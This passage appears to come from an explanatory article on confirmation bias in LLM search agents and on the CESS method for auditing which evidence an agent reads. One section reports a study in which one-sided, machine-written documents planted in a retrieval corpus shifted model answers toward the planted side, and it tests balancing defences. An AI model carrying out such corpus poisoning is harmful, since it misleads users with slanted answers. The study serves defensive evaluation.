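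The player has 20 turns. On each turn it either guesses the category or proposes three new words, along with its current hypothesis and reasons. Unlike the models in Jhaveri and colleagues' game, it learns whether a guess is right. A separate instance of the same model gives the answers and labels each test as positive or negative, using the player's hypothesis and reasons to judge what the player expected.

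Across the 12 models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation -0.779). GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75 percent, and only 27 percent of its tests were positive. The models that answer without long reasoning ran positive tests 66 to 82 percent of the time, and the best of them solved 41 percent of its games.

These models differ in many ways besides how they test, so Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared games played by the same model. GPT-5.2-Chat's share of positive tests was 20 percent in the games it solved and 50 percent in those it failed. After adjusting for differences between the players, a higher share went with much lower odds of success, while wrong answers from the other instance made no clear difference. This is better evidence than the correlation across models, but the analysis did not adjust for the difficulty of each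 category. Games about artifacts (man-made objects) had the lowest success rates and the highest shares of positive tests, so some of the relation may come from hard games rather than poor testing.

Bertolazzi and colleagues went further than earlier studies by checking whether negative tests were the right ones. For every test, they had GPT-5-Mini label how the player's hypothesis related to the hidden category. If the category is "animal", the hypothesis "mammal" is too narrow, "living thing" is too broad, "carnivore" partly overlaps and "mineral" is disjoint. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests. The exception was GPT-5.2-Chat, whose hypotheses more often partly overlapped with the category.

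The researchers used these labels to calculate how often a test conclusively refuted the player's hypothesis. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, 59 percent, and Llama-4-Maverick the lowest, 18 percent. The correlation between this rate and the share of positive tests was -0.937, so in these games the share strongly indicates whether a model is running tests that can prove it wrong. This is expected, because most of the hypotheses were too narrow, and only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that negative testing is not better everywhere. In games built so that hypotheses start too broad, the correlation could well be positive.

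For example, in one of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games, the hidden category was "artifact" and the starting words were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid". The model's first hypothesis was devices with electromagnetic coils. Negative tests helped at first. Capacitors conformed, and then so did gears, which showed that the category was wider than coils and wider than electrical parts. The model then moved to "tangible physical objects", which is too broad because it includes rocks and rivers. It ran another negative test, with "happiness", "freedom" and "velocity". They did not conform, as expected, so the model guessed "tangible physical objects" and was wrong. A positive test with natural objects could have refuted the hypothesis. The model tried "rock", "tree" and "river" six turns later, and they did not conform.

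Nine of its 14 tests in that game were negative, so only 36 percent were positive. By the fourteenth turn it had learned that desks, chairs and lamps fit the rule and that natural objects do not, but it never guessed "man-made objects". Instead it tried the number of syllables and the letter "o". Such guesses about spelling or sound appeared in 92 percent of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games. That figure somewhat overstates the link with failure, because failed games last all 20 turns, while the model's successful games averaged fewer than six and so left less time for such guesses. Still, as in the number game, varied testing did not make up for failing to guess the correct rule.

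### When is a high share of positive tests a fault?

A high share is a fault if the investigator had reason to suspect its hypothesis was too narrow and did nothing to check. Usually the reason is that the hypothesis came from a few similar examples, as it did in Wason's game and in FALSIFYBENCH. An agent that reads three crash reports from the same office and blames that office's network should look at crashes elsewhere before it looks at more machines in the office. A high share is also a fault if the phenomenon is common, or if missed cases would be especially harmful.

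If the positive tests have low diagnosticity, the agent is testing badly, but replacing them with negative tests won't necessarily help. A 1980 experiment with DAX and MED labels, which later inspired the Dual-Goal prompt, makes the share of positive tests look even less important. People who looked for both a DAX rule and a MED rule did much better than people in Wason's original task, although Klayman and Ha point out that these participants used even fewer negative tests. They tested the MED rule with triples they expected to be MED. Those triples would have counted as negative tests of the DAX rule, so the share depended partly on which rule we assume the person was testing.

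Sensible positive tests can still lead to a bad answer if the investigator forgets what they could not reveal. McKenzie, following a later paper by Klayman, argues that Wason's students made this mistake. It was reasonable for them to test triples that fitted their guess, but they were too confident afterwards. Similarly, an agent that checked only updated machines and found more crashes on all of them can reasonably report that the update seems to cause crashes, but not that nothing else causes them.

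In the crash case, three of the agent's five tests were positive tests. If a tenth of the company's machines have the update and crashes rose on about a tenth of all its machines, the agent should probably have checked more updated machines.

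## What evidence was there to find?

In the crash case, eight of the ten documents the agent opened supported the claim that the update caused the rise in crashes. Suppose there were 50 documents it could have opened. If 40 of them supported the claim, an agent that picked ten at random would also have opened about eight that did. If only 25 did, something probably skewed the agent's selection towards supporting documents.

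Judging the share therefore requires comparing the evidence the agent gathered with the evidence available to it. Xiao and colleagues call the fixed set of documents used for this comparison the candidate pool. The simplest way to compare them is to calculate what fraction of each side's documents the agent read.

| Pool of 50 documents | Supporting documents read | Opposing documents read |
|---|---|---|
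| 40 supporting, 10 opposing | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 25 supporting, 25 opposing | 8 of 25 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| 45 supporting, 5 opposing | 8 of 45 (about 18%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The share of supporting documents is 80 percent in every row. With 40 supporting documents in the pool, that share is neutral, because the agent read both sides at the same rate. With 25 on each side, it read supporting documents at four times the rate of opposing ones. With 45 and 5, its reading tilted towards the opposing side, and anyone who looked only at the share would suspect an agent that had perhaps gone out of its way to find counterevidence. (With only ten documents, some of these differences could be due to chance.)

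Counting documents treats them all as equally strong. Xiao and colleagues instead average the documents' scores, which run from -1 to 1, once over the pool and once over the documents the agent read. If every document in the crash case scored either 1 or -1, the documents the agent read would average 0.6, and the three pools would average 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The method also allows weights for quality or duplicated sources, which could matter a lot here because 30 of the 40 supporting documents might repeat the same forum post.

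### What does "available" mean?

An evaluator has to decide which documents count as available evidence, and that choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the agent was biased. A document might count because it exists somewhere, because the agent's tools can reach it, because the agent's queries returned it, or because the agent could have read it within its budget.

Suppose 120 documents about the crashes exist, and 70 of them are in a graphics-card maker's private files. The agent can reach the other 50, which are evenly split. It puts "update crash bug" in every query. Its searches return 20 documents, and it opens ten of them.

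| Documents counted as available | Supporting | Opposing | Supporting documents read | Opposing documents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that exist | 50 | 70 | 16% | about 3% |
| All the agent can reach | 25 | 25 | 32% | 8% |
| All that surfaced | 16 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

Four in five of the surfaced documents supported the agent's suspicion because of the queries it chose. A search for "causes of crashes this month" might have surfaced ten documents on each side. Counting only the surfaced documents makes the agent look perfectly even-handed because it misses the slant in the queries. The more the agent slants them, the less biased its choice of what to open will look.

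Small differences in wording can skew what a search finds. White and Horvitz, in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, cite earlier research which found that health queries with words such as "can" and "help" bring up more pages that present a treatment as effective. Making the agent search from several starting points can reduce the problem. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes an agent that gives each of several hypotheses its own search branch and budget, so that one early direction does not suppress the alternatives. In the crash case, one branch could start from the update, another from the graphics driver and a third from failing hardware.

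An evaluator who counts all the evidence that exists makes the opposite mistake, faulting the agent for missing files it could not open. The user's answer may be wrong without those files, but the evaluator can't use them to judge how the agent searched.

A document can also be easy to access but not appear near the top of search results. White and Horvitz asked people to search for whether medical treatments work, and judged the answers against Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence by expert panels. Summaries of these reviews were online, but none appeared among the top-ranked results for the questions in the study. Someone who clicked on those results without favoring either side would still have missed the summaries.

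The agent's budget matters because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context. According to *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026), a substantial part of what agents read before they find their first relevant source is not evidence. The paper proposes that agents explore candidate documents through the index and read the full text selectively, which leaves more context for other documents.

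A reading limit can also restrict one side more than the other. Suppose the supporting documents are two-page forum threads, the opposing ones are 20-page analyses of crash logs, and the agent can read at most 60 pages. It read eight threads and two analyses, which is 56 pages, 40 of them from the opposing side. Five documents from each side would have taken 110 pages, and a third analysis would have left no room for any threads. Given the limit, the agent gave the opposing side a generous share of its reading.

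The best way to judge whether an agent searched one-sidedly is probably to compare what it read with what an even-handed agent could have read using the same tools and budget. Comparing what it read with the documents its searches returned tests only whether the agent chose fairly from the lists it saw. Nobody can list every document an agent could have reached on the open web, so researchers usually have to fix a pool in advance. Xiao and colleagues describe their pool average as a standard for that pool only, not as a claim about the whole web or the right answer.

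### What do people choose when both sides are available?

Some experiments on people avoid the problem by making both sides equally available. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) briefly showed participants two patches of dots and asked which had more. After choosing, participants had four seconds to look at the patches again, one at a time, switching as often as they liked, and then chose again. Since the task depends on the difference between the patches, they had no obvious reason to look at one more than the other.

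Participants spent more time on the patch they had already chosen, especially when they were confident in their choice. The longer they looked at it, the less likely they were to change their minds. A second experiment, which tracked eye movements, included a version in which the researchers set the viewing times, often showing one patch three times as long as the other. In that version, extra time on the chosen patch had no detectable effect on whether people changed their minds. Kaanders and colleagues conclude that a lopsided sample affects the next decision only when people choose it themselves. Viewing time may also have partly reflected a decision people had already made, though the researchers doubt that this explains the whole effect.

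The experiment shows that an earlier choice can influence what people examine even when the options are equally accessible. It doesn't quite show a preference for confirming evidence, because a longer look at the chosen patch could reveal that it has fewer dots than the person thought, just as checking an updated machine could reveal that it works normally. Kaanders and colleagues suggest that trying to rule out the leading hypothesis before turning to others may be useful. The chosen patch also stayed highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn some attention to it.

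The task in White and Horvitz's study is closer to what an agent does. Participants estimated the chance that a treatment works, from 0 to 100, then saw a page of search results and could open as many as they liked. One version used Bing's results in their original order. The other used lists the researchers built for 40 questions, each with five pages indicating that the treatment helps and five indicating that it does not, in random order. The table shows the percentage of clicks on "helps" pages, out of all clicks on pages that took a side.

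| Belief before searching | Bing's own lists | Balanced lists |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment does not help (below 30) | 39% | 35% |
| Unsure (30 to 70) | 61% | 59% |
| Treatment helps (above 70) | 75% | 70% |

The 75 percent in the last row is hard to interpret by itself, because Bing's lists leaned towards "helps". Other people read each page and estimated from it the chance that the treatment works, and their estimates averaged about 64 out of 100. With the balanced lists, a person who clicked at random would choose "helps" pages half the time. Believers chose them 70 percent of the time and doubters 35 percent, so both groups favoured pages that agreed with them.

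The unsure participants chose "helps" pages 59 percent of the time, which suggests a general preference for good news or positive answers. Compared with them, believers were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a "helps" page, and doubters about 23 points less likely. The believers therefore look more biased than the doubters when measured against an even split, but less biased when measured against the unsure participants.

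Balancing the lists changed the percentages by only three to five points, so most of the difference between believers and doubters seems to come from their choices. But White and Horvitz didn't assign the beliefs, so people who doubted a treatment may also have differed in other ways, such as which websites they trusted. Researchers can avoid this problem with an agent by planting the hypothesis themselves.

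In ordinary use, people see different results because they search for different things. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) recorded what Google showed several hundred Americans around the 2018 and 2020 elections, and which results they followed. It scored each news site from -1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans), and compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

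| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap grew when people chose what to follow, and was largest for their browsing as a whole. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices mattered more than Google's ranking, but the evidence for this is uneven. After the researchers adjusted for the wording of queries, strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning sources than independents did, but strong Democrats didn't differ reliably from independents. The last row, which covers all browsing, is the hardest to interpret because people reach many sites without a search engine and nobody recorded what else they could have visited.

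The wording of queries also helped to explain the small differences in what Google showed people. In 2020, for example, strong Republicans saw slightly different news from independents, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the queries. Google apparently did not tailor results much to people's politics. In a study that aims to judge an agent's whole search, the same adjustment would be a mistake, because the agent's choice of queries is part of what is being judged.

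### Even-handed reading from a skewed pool

An agent can read supporting and opposing documents at the same rate and still reach the wrong conclusion. People whose computers crashed after the update are more likely to post about it than people whose computers kept working. The pool could therefore contain 40 supporting documents and 10 opposing ones even if the update were harmless, and an even-handed agent would probably still blame the update. Publication bias is a similar problem in the scientific literature, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none.

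Search engines can add their own skew. The research that White and Horvitz cite traced the lean towards "helps" to the words in people's queries, the engine's use of past clicks, and the larger number of "helps" pages in its index. If many people click on pages that match a popular belief, an engine that learns from clicks may rank those pages higher for everyone. An agent with no preference of its own could therefore gather evidence skewed by the confirmation bias of earlier human searchers.

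The quality of the available evidence mattered in White and Horvitz's study. Each question had three possible answers (the treatment helps, it doesn't help, or the evidence is inconclusive), and Bing's top result matched the Cochrane review for only 34 percent of the questions. After searching, participants changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as the reverse.

Someone can also skew a pool of evidence on purpose. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, using 210 controversial questions on 42 topics. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the top results to a language model to answer from. The model doesn't write queries or choose which documents to open, so it can't slant the search.

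The researchers started with about 52,000 documents and added two to seven per topic, all arguing for the same side. A language model wrote the additions. Two people checked 252 of them and judged that every one made verifiable claims supported by its sources. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the top five documents and wrote a short answer. Another model labelled the answer as supporting (1), neutral (0) or opposing (-1), and the researchers averaged the labels across all questions.

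When the planted documents made up an average of 6.4 percent of the pro-and-con documents on a topic, the average answer was +0.115 if they argued in favour and -0.129 if they argued against. At 18.9 percent, the averages were +0.373 and -0.325. In a separate test without planted documents, the average was +0.043. Four models from other companies also shifted towards the planted side, although Google's Gemma-4-31B moved only to -0.095 when the planted documents argued against.

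Yang and colleagues then tried to correct the skew before it reached the model. A small classifier labels the top 20 results by side, and the system picks the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and the top neutral one, searching further down the ranking if there are too few of any kind. The full method also adds an instruction telling the model that the material may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on both sides. The table gives the average answer at the highest level of planting, where 0 means supporting and opposing answers were equally common.

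| What the model received | Planted documents in favour | Planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | -0.325 |
| Five random documents from the top 20 | +0.330 | -0.234 |
| Top five, with the instruction | +0.256 | -0.291 |
| Balanced five | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced five, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Changing the mix of documents accounted for most of the improvement. Random selection left most of the skew in place, even though it favors neither side. The instruction alone also did little, particularly against the opposing documents. Telling a model to consider both sides can't supply arguments missing from the documents. At the lowest level of planting, the full method moved the averages in the right direction, but by too little to rule out chance.

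Strongly supporting answers to some questions can cancel strongly opposing answers to others, so an average near zero does not mean that each answer was balanced. The study also used a single search method and only English documents. An agent that can search again might do better than this system if it notices that its results are one-sided, or worse if it keeps searching in the same direction.

The balancing rule suits questions on which both sides have a real case, and Yang and colleagues chose such questions. It is a poor rule for the crash case, which has a factual answer. If 45 of 50 documents blame the update because it did cause the crashes, giving the agent two documents on each side would make the cause look disputed when it isn't. For factual questions, it seems better for the agent to consider how each document was produced. Complaints come only from people who chose to write,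 whereas a log can cover every machine, including those that didn't crash.

### Why checking citations doesn't help

Checking whether each source supports the sentence that cites it catches invented sources and careless reading. But the check uses only the report and the documents it cites, so it cannot detect evidence the agent left unread.

Fact-checking the documents doesn't solve this either. The documents that Yang and colleagues planted would mostly pass, and so would an accurate summary of them. Yang and colleagues point out that the more faithfully a model follows its documents, the more likely it is to reproduce their slant. If developers improve only the accuracy of a system's citations, the system may become better at passing on a one-sided selection of documents.

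Their test without planted documents shows that a score for source support can miss a change in coverage. GPT-5.4 used five-point scales to rate answers written from the top five documents and answers written using the full balancing method. The rating for how well the answers covered the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51 with balancing, while the rating for how well sources supported the answers barely changed, from 4.81 to 4.79.

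In the crash case, a checker could confirm every citation in the agent's report and give it the same perfect score whether the pool held 25, 40 or 45 supporting documents. To tell these cases apart, the checker would need to know about the 40 documents the agent didn't open.

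## How can what an agent read be compared with what it could have read?

One way is to compare the average score of the documents the agent opened with the average for the whole candidate pool. This is easy once someone has scored every document, but scoring them all takes a lot of work, most of it on documents the agent never opened. Xiao and colleagues developed a method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), that estimates the pool average from the scores of only the opened documents and a record of the search. The record must include how likely the agent was to choose each document and how likely it was to continue after each choice.

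### Counting unlikely documents more heavily

Pollsters have long used the basic idea. If a survey reaches young people at half the rate of everyone else, the pollster can count each young person's answer twice.

Suppose a pool holds four documents about the crashes. Two support the hypothesis that the update is to blame and score +1, and two oppose it and score -1, so the pool average is 0. The agent opens just one document. Because it favours its hypothesis, it opens each supporting document with a probability of 0.4 and each opposing one with a probability of 0.1. In its simplest form, the correction divides the score of the opened document by the number of documents in the pool times the probability of opening that one:

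corrected value of a supporting document = 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.625

corrected value of an opposing document = -1 / (4 × 0.1) = -2.5

| Document opened | How often | Plain score | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 80% of runs | +1 | 0.625 |
| Opposing | 20% of runs | -1 | -2.5 |
| Average over many runs | | 0.6 | 0 |

The plain score averages 0.6 over many runs, which reflects the agent's preference. The corrected value averages 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × (-2.5) = 0, which is the true average of the pool.

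This works because the probabilities cancel. If the agent opens a document with probability p, that document contributes p × score / (N × p) to the long-run average, where N is the number of documents in the pool. This equals score / N, which is what the document contributes to the pool average. The correction is therefore unbiased however one-sided the agent is, provided that every document had some chance of being opened.

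But no single run gives the right answer. Four runs in five give 0.625, which still favours the hypothesis, and the fifth gives -2.5, which is lower than any pool average could be. The corrected value and the plain score are both off by 1 on average, but the corrected value's largest error is two and a half times the plain score's.

*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2022) recounts a famous example of this problem by the statistician Basu. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but will weigh only one. His statistician gives Sambo, a typical elephant, a 99 percent chance of selection and splits the remaining 1 percent equally among the other 49. If Sambo is drawn, the formula estimates the herd's total weight as 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If Jumbo, the biggest, is drawn, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates average out to the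 right total over many draws, but each one is far too low or far too high.

Weighting by probability can be more stable when the evaluator sets the probabilities. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a similar correction this way to measure a model's error rate from a small number of labelled test cases. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) explains that the evaluator should ideally choose each case with a probability proportional to the model's error on it, which gives a steadier estimate than giving every case the same probability. A search agent, however, chooses documents for its own purposes. If it is one-sided, it gives the lowest probabilities to the documents that would change the estimate most. The correction is therefore least stable for one-sided agents, even though they need it most.

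### The full formula

CESS adds two things to this basic correction. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool from information available in advance. The formula also allows for the agent stopping early. If K is the maximum number of rounds,

full estimate = average prediction over the pool + (1/K) × sum over the rounds reached of (score - prediction) / (N × p × s)

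Here p is the probability of choosing that document in that round, and s is the probability that the search reaches that round.

The average prediction covers all the documents, including those the agent never opened. The rest of the formula uses the opened documents to correct that average. For one opened document, the score minus the prediction is the prediction's error, and dividing this error by N × p gives an estimate of the average error across the pool.

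Good predictions make the estimate vary much less. If the model predicted 0.8 for the supporting documents in the example and -0.8 for the opposing ones, the two possible estimates would be 0.125 and -0.5 instead of 0.625 and -2.5. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. If the model predicted 0.5 for all four documents, the possible estimates would be 0.8125 and -3.25, which still average 0.

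The s in the formula corrects for biased stopping. Suppose an agent picks documents at random from a large, evenly split pool and reads at most two. It always reads a second document if the first is opposing, but does so only a quarter of the time if the first is supporting. Its choice of documents is fair, but the average score of the documents it reads in a run will be about 0.19 over many runs, because it usually stops after a supporting document. When it does continue after one, s is 0.25, so the formula counts the second document four times. The formula divides by K even when the agent stops early, because the heavier weights on later rounds already make up for the runs that ended before them.

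Early documents also influence later queries, but the correction still works because p is the probability of choosing a document given everything the agent has done so far. The cancellation therefore holds in each round, whatever came before it.

Xiao and colleagues tested the selection and stopping weights in a simulation with 500 pools and 12 runs on each. When the simulated search favoured one side, the formula's average error was 0.080 without selection weights and -0.005 with them. The stopping weights made much less difference. When stopping depended on what the search had found but selection was fair, the average error was about -0.009 without stopping weights and -0.003 with them.

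### Keeping only part of the correction

To make the estimate steadier, CESS moves it back towards the average prediction, a technique called shrinkage:

CESS estimate = average prediction + λ × (full estimate - average prediction)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate does not use the documents the agent read, and at 1 it includes the full correction. If the result still falls outside the range from -1 to 1, CESS sets it to the nearer limit.

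In the four-document example with all predictions at zero and λ at 0.5, the two possible estimates become 0.3125 and -1. The expected value of the estimate is 0.05 instead of 0, so it is slightly biased, but its average distance from the truth falls from 1 to 0.45. The example favors the method because the average prediction happens to equal the pool average of 0. If every prediction had been 0.5, shrinkage would have pulled the estimate towards 0.5 instead.

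Other methods also gain stability by accepting a little bias. Datta and Polson describe one that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. It works well with many observations, but with only one document it returns that document's own score. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, shrink the individual weights, whereas Xiao and colleagues shrink the whole correction. They chose λ on separate tuning questions, and it was about 0.55 in their main experiment.

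### Documents the agent could never have opened

If the agent had no chance of opening a document, no weight can make up for its absence. Xiao and colleagues then give a range instead of a single estimate. Let u be the fraction of the pool that the agent could not have opened, and r the average score of the rest. The missing documents might all score -1 or all score +1, so

lowest possible pool average = (1 - u) × r - u

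highest possible pool average = (1 - u) × r + u

If the search tool in the four-document example never returns one of the two opposing documents, then u is 0.25, r is 1/3, and the pool average must lie between 0 and 0.5. The true value, 0, is at the lower end of that range.

The range is always 2u wide. If 10 of the 50 documents in the crash case were out of reach, it would be 0.4 wide, which might still be useful. But an agent that always opens the top result has no chance of opening anything else. In a simulation with this kind of fixed choice, only 3.6 percent of documents were reachable on average. The range contained the true average in all 16,000 cases, but this was almost certain to happen because the range would typically have covered about 1.93 of the 2 points on the scale.

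### Does the correction work on real questions?

The main test used 200 questions from the dataset of medical reviews described in *MS2* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021). Each question is about a treatment's effect on an outcome, and its pool is the set of studies that one review covered. The 200 pools contain 3,169 studies, or about 16 each. A study's score is the probability that it found an increase in the outcome minus the probability that it found a decrease, so a study with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 scores 0.6.

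Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each searched every pool three times, with four rounds per search. The results were in their original order in the first search, with supporting studies first in the second, and with opposing studies first in the third, for a total of 1,200 runs. In the table, "error" is the average distance between the estimate and the true pool average. "Sensitivity to order" is how much the estimate changes between the supporting-first and opposing-first runs.

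| Method | Error | Sensitivity to order |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every question | 0.2733 | 0 |
| Predictions only | 0.2571 | 0 |
| Plain average of the documents read | 0.1743 | 0.2445 |
| Probability weights without predictions, unshrunk | 0.1883 | 0.2573 |
| Full formula, unshrunk | 0.1893 | 0.2626 |
| CESS | 0.1583 | 0.1481 |

CESS reduced the error by 9 percent and the sensitivity to order by 39 percent compared with the plain average. Low sensitivity to order is not enough by itself, since a method that ignores what the agent read isn't affected by order.

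Both unshrunk corrections did worse than the plain average on both measures. With only four documents per run, the noise from the weights apparently exceeded the bias they removed. The corrections were meant to remove the effect of order but left the estimates more sensitive to it, probably because two noisy estimates usually differ even when their long-run averages are equal. In the four-document example, two runs under identical conditions would give corrected values more than 3 points apart about a third of the time.

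In a simulation with thousands of artificial pools, the unshrunk correction reduced the gap between the two orders from 0.7478 to 0.0014, presumably because the noise averaged out. An evaluator who can run an agent many times on each question may therefore get good results from the unshrunk correction, but one with a single short run should not rely on it.

CESS improves most on the plain average when the agent has read very little. After one document, a version of CESS that sets λ separately for each question cut the error for Qwen2.5-32B by 41 percent, from 0.3687 to 0.2157. After four documents, it cut the error by only 9 percent.

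Xiao and colleagues also tried CESS on Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, running on Qwen2.5-32B. They replaced its search tool with one that searched a fixed pool and recorded the probability of selecting each document. The 36 questions came from a dataset introduced in *Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (2019), which contains arguments for and against about a thousand claims. They ran each question three times in each of two orders, for a total of 216 runs. The table covers the first two documents in each run. The last column shows how often the estimate and the pool average disagreed about whether the evidence was supporting, opposing or roughly neutral.

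| Method | Error | Sensitivity to order | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0.2404 | 0 | 33% |
| Plain average of the documents read | 0.5727 | 0.5849 | 49% |
| Full formula, unshrunk | 0.3053 | 0.1492 | 33% |
| CESS | 0.2287 | 0.0746 | 31% |

CESS reduced the error by 60 percent and the sensitivity to order by 87 percent. These gains are much larger than on the medical questions, and here even the unshrunk formula beat the plain average. But the predictions alone, which use nothing the agent read, reduced the error from 0.5727 to 0.2404, about 97 percent of the improvement. The sensitivity of CESS is exactly half that of the unshrunk formula because λ was 0.5 in this experiment, and moving every estimate halfway to a fixed number halves the differences between them.

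### What the probabilities add

Shrinkage makes almost any estimate steadier, so the value of CESS depends on whether its selection probabilities add anything beyond shrinkage. The clearest evidence comes from searches of up to ten rounds on 36 questions from the same dataset of arguments, where Xiao and colleagues recalculated the CESS estimates from the same runs without the probabilities. The probabilities made the estimates much less sensitive to the order of the results but no more accurate. Without them, sensitivity to order rose from 0.1608 to 0.4346, while the error hardly changed, from 0.3103 to 0.3071.

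In the same experiment, a much simpler method had an error of 0.2427, lower than that of CESS. It takes the plain average of the documents read and moves it three quarters of the way towards the typical pool average in the tuning questions. Even answering every question with that typical value, without reading any documents, gave an error of 0.2787. CESS also got the direction of the evidence wrong in 52 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for the plain average.

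Xiao and colleagues compared CESS more systematically with shrinkage that uses no probabilities, across 28 combinations of dataset, model, search length and predictions. When they adjusted the methods to have the same error, CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 cases and more sensitive in none. When they adjusted them to be equally sensitive, CESS had lower error in 3 cases and higher error in 10. They detected no difference in the remaining cases. Both results can hold because the two methods trade accuracy against stability differently, so one can do better at one setting and worse at another.

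There is fairly good evidence that CESS reduces the influence of the order of results, but only weak evidence that it estimates the pool more accurately than simpler forms of shrinkage. The results are also hard to treat as repeated tests of one method, because the number the estimate shrinks towards, the value of λ, and the order of clipping and shrinkage all varied between experiments, although Xiao and colleagues fixed them before each evaluation.

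### Why the corrected estimate can't show how far a search shifted the reading

Suppose a second agent searches the same four-document pool and opens each document with probability 0.25. Over many runs, the documents it reads average 0, while those the first agent reads average 0.6. Replacing the second agent with the first therefore raises the average of the documents read by 0.6. But the unshrunk correction gives both agents a long-run average of 0, so their corrected estimates do not differ on average.

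Xiao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Call the way an agent writes queries, chooses documents and stops its search policy. If an estimator has the pool average as its expected value under every policy, then for any two policies

expected difference between the estimates = pool average - pool average = 0

This is true no matter how differently the two agents searched. The better the correction works, the less an evaluator can learn about the agents by comparing corrected estimates. If an evaluator ran an agent with and without a suggested answer and the corrected estimates matched, the match would not be evidence that the suggestion left the search unchanged.

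Despite the proof, an agent's plain average can still be compared with its corrected estimate. An agent that chose documents completely at random for a fixed number of rounds would, on average, read a fair sample of the pool. The gap between the plain average and the corrected one, 0.6 for the first agent, therefore estimates how far an agent's reading departs from random reading. The gap doesn't show whether the agent's hypothesis caused it, but seeded-hypothesis experiments test this.

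### Separating selection from stopping

To measure the effects of a policy directly, Xiao and colleagues ran searches in which they changed one part of it at a time. Either the agent's own selection method chose the documents or the choice was completely random, and the search either ran for ten rounds or stopped when the agent decided. Combining these gives four conditions:

| | Ten rounds | Agent decides when to stop |
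|---|---|---|
| Random choice | A | B |
| Agent's choice | C | D |

Each letter is the plain average of the documents read in that condition. The selection effect is C - A and the stopping effect is B - A. The total effect, D - A, can differ from the sum of the two because an agent may stop differently after reading documents it chose itself. The 4,800 runs covered 200 medical questions, two models and four conditions, with three repeats of each combination. When the agents controlled stopping, they read for about five rounds on average.

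The researchers then used the intraclass correlation to check whether the effects for each question were consistent across the three repeats. It is close to 1 if repeats of the same question differ little compared with the differences between questions, and close to 0 if they don't. It was 0.68 for selection with both models, but 0.10 for stopping. How an agent chooses documents therefore shifts its reading fairly consistently on a given question. The stopping effects for individual questions were mostly noise, so Xiao and colleagues decided against labelling each question as a failure of selection or of stopping.

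Biased stopping could still be common and harmful. The stopping effect might be about the same size on every question, which would also produce a low correlation. B - A shows only what happens when the agent stops while reading randomly selected documents. If an agent stops early mainly when its own slanted queries keep producing support, the difference would show up in D.

The experiment also tested whether the difference between two CESS estimates tracks the selection effect. The rank correlation was 0.27 for OLMo3-7B and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-32B, and close to zero for both when the researchers held the sequence of queries fixed. The proof predicts a weak relation, though noise in the estimates would also have weakened it. The proof applies to unbiased estimates, and shrinkage makes CESS slightly biased, so the small correlation that remained does not contradict it.

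Rerunning agents thousands of times is expensive. Off-policy evaluation could in principle avoid this by estimating from old search records how a different agent would have searched. But it requires multiplying together a weight for every decision in the run, and Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that this product grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the two agents' probabilities differ by a factor of 2 at each step, the product can reach 1,024 after ten steps. CESS avoids most of this growth because it needs only the current round's selection probability to estimate the pool average, and the only probabilities it multiplies across rounds are those of continuing.

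### What the method requires

CESS needs a fixed pool, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether an agent read a fair sample of the open web. It is most useful when the pool is too large to score completely. If a test has only a few dozen documents, an evaluator can score them all and calculate the exact pool average without predictions or weights.

The probabilities are harder to obtain. In the ten-round experiment, the language model wrote the queries, but a separate program, the controller, chose the documents. It drew them at random, favoring those that matched the query or came early in the assigned order, and gave every document in the pool at least a small chance. The model could recommend stopping, but the controller made that decision at random too, with the probability of stopping set at 0.75 or 0.10 depending on the model's recommendation. The logged probabilities therefore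 reflect the controller's rules, not how likely the model would have been to pick each document or stop on its own.

Most agents name the document they want to open. To audit one, an evaluator would have to add a random step, which changes the agent, or estimate the probability that it opens each document, perhaps by running it many times from the same point. In one simulation, estimated probabilities worked about as well as exact ones, with errors of 0.0570 and 0.0576. But λ was only 0.05 in that simulation, so mistakes in the probabilities could hardly have affected the result.

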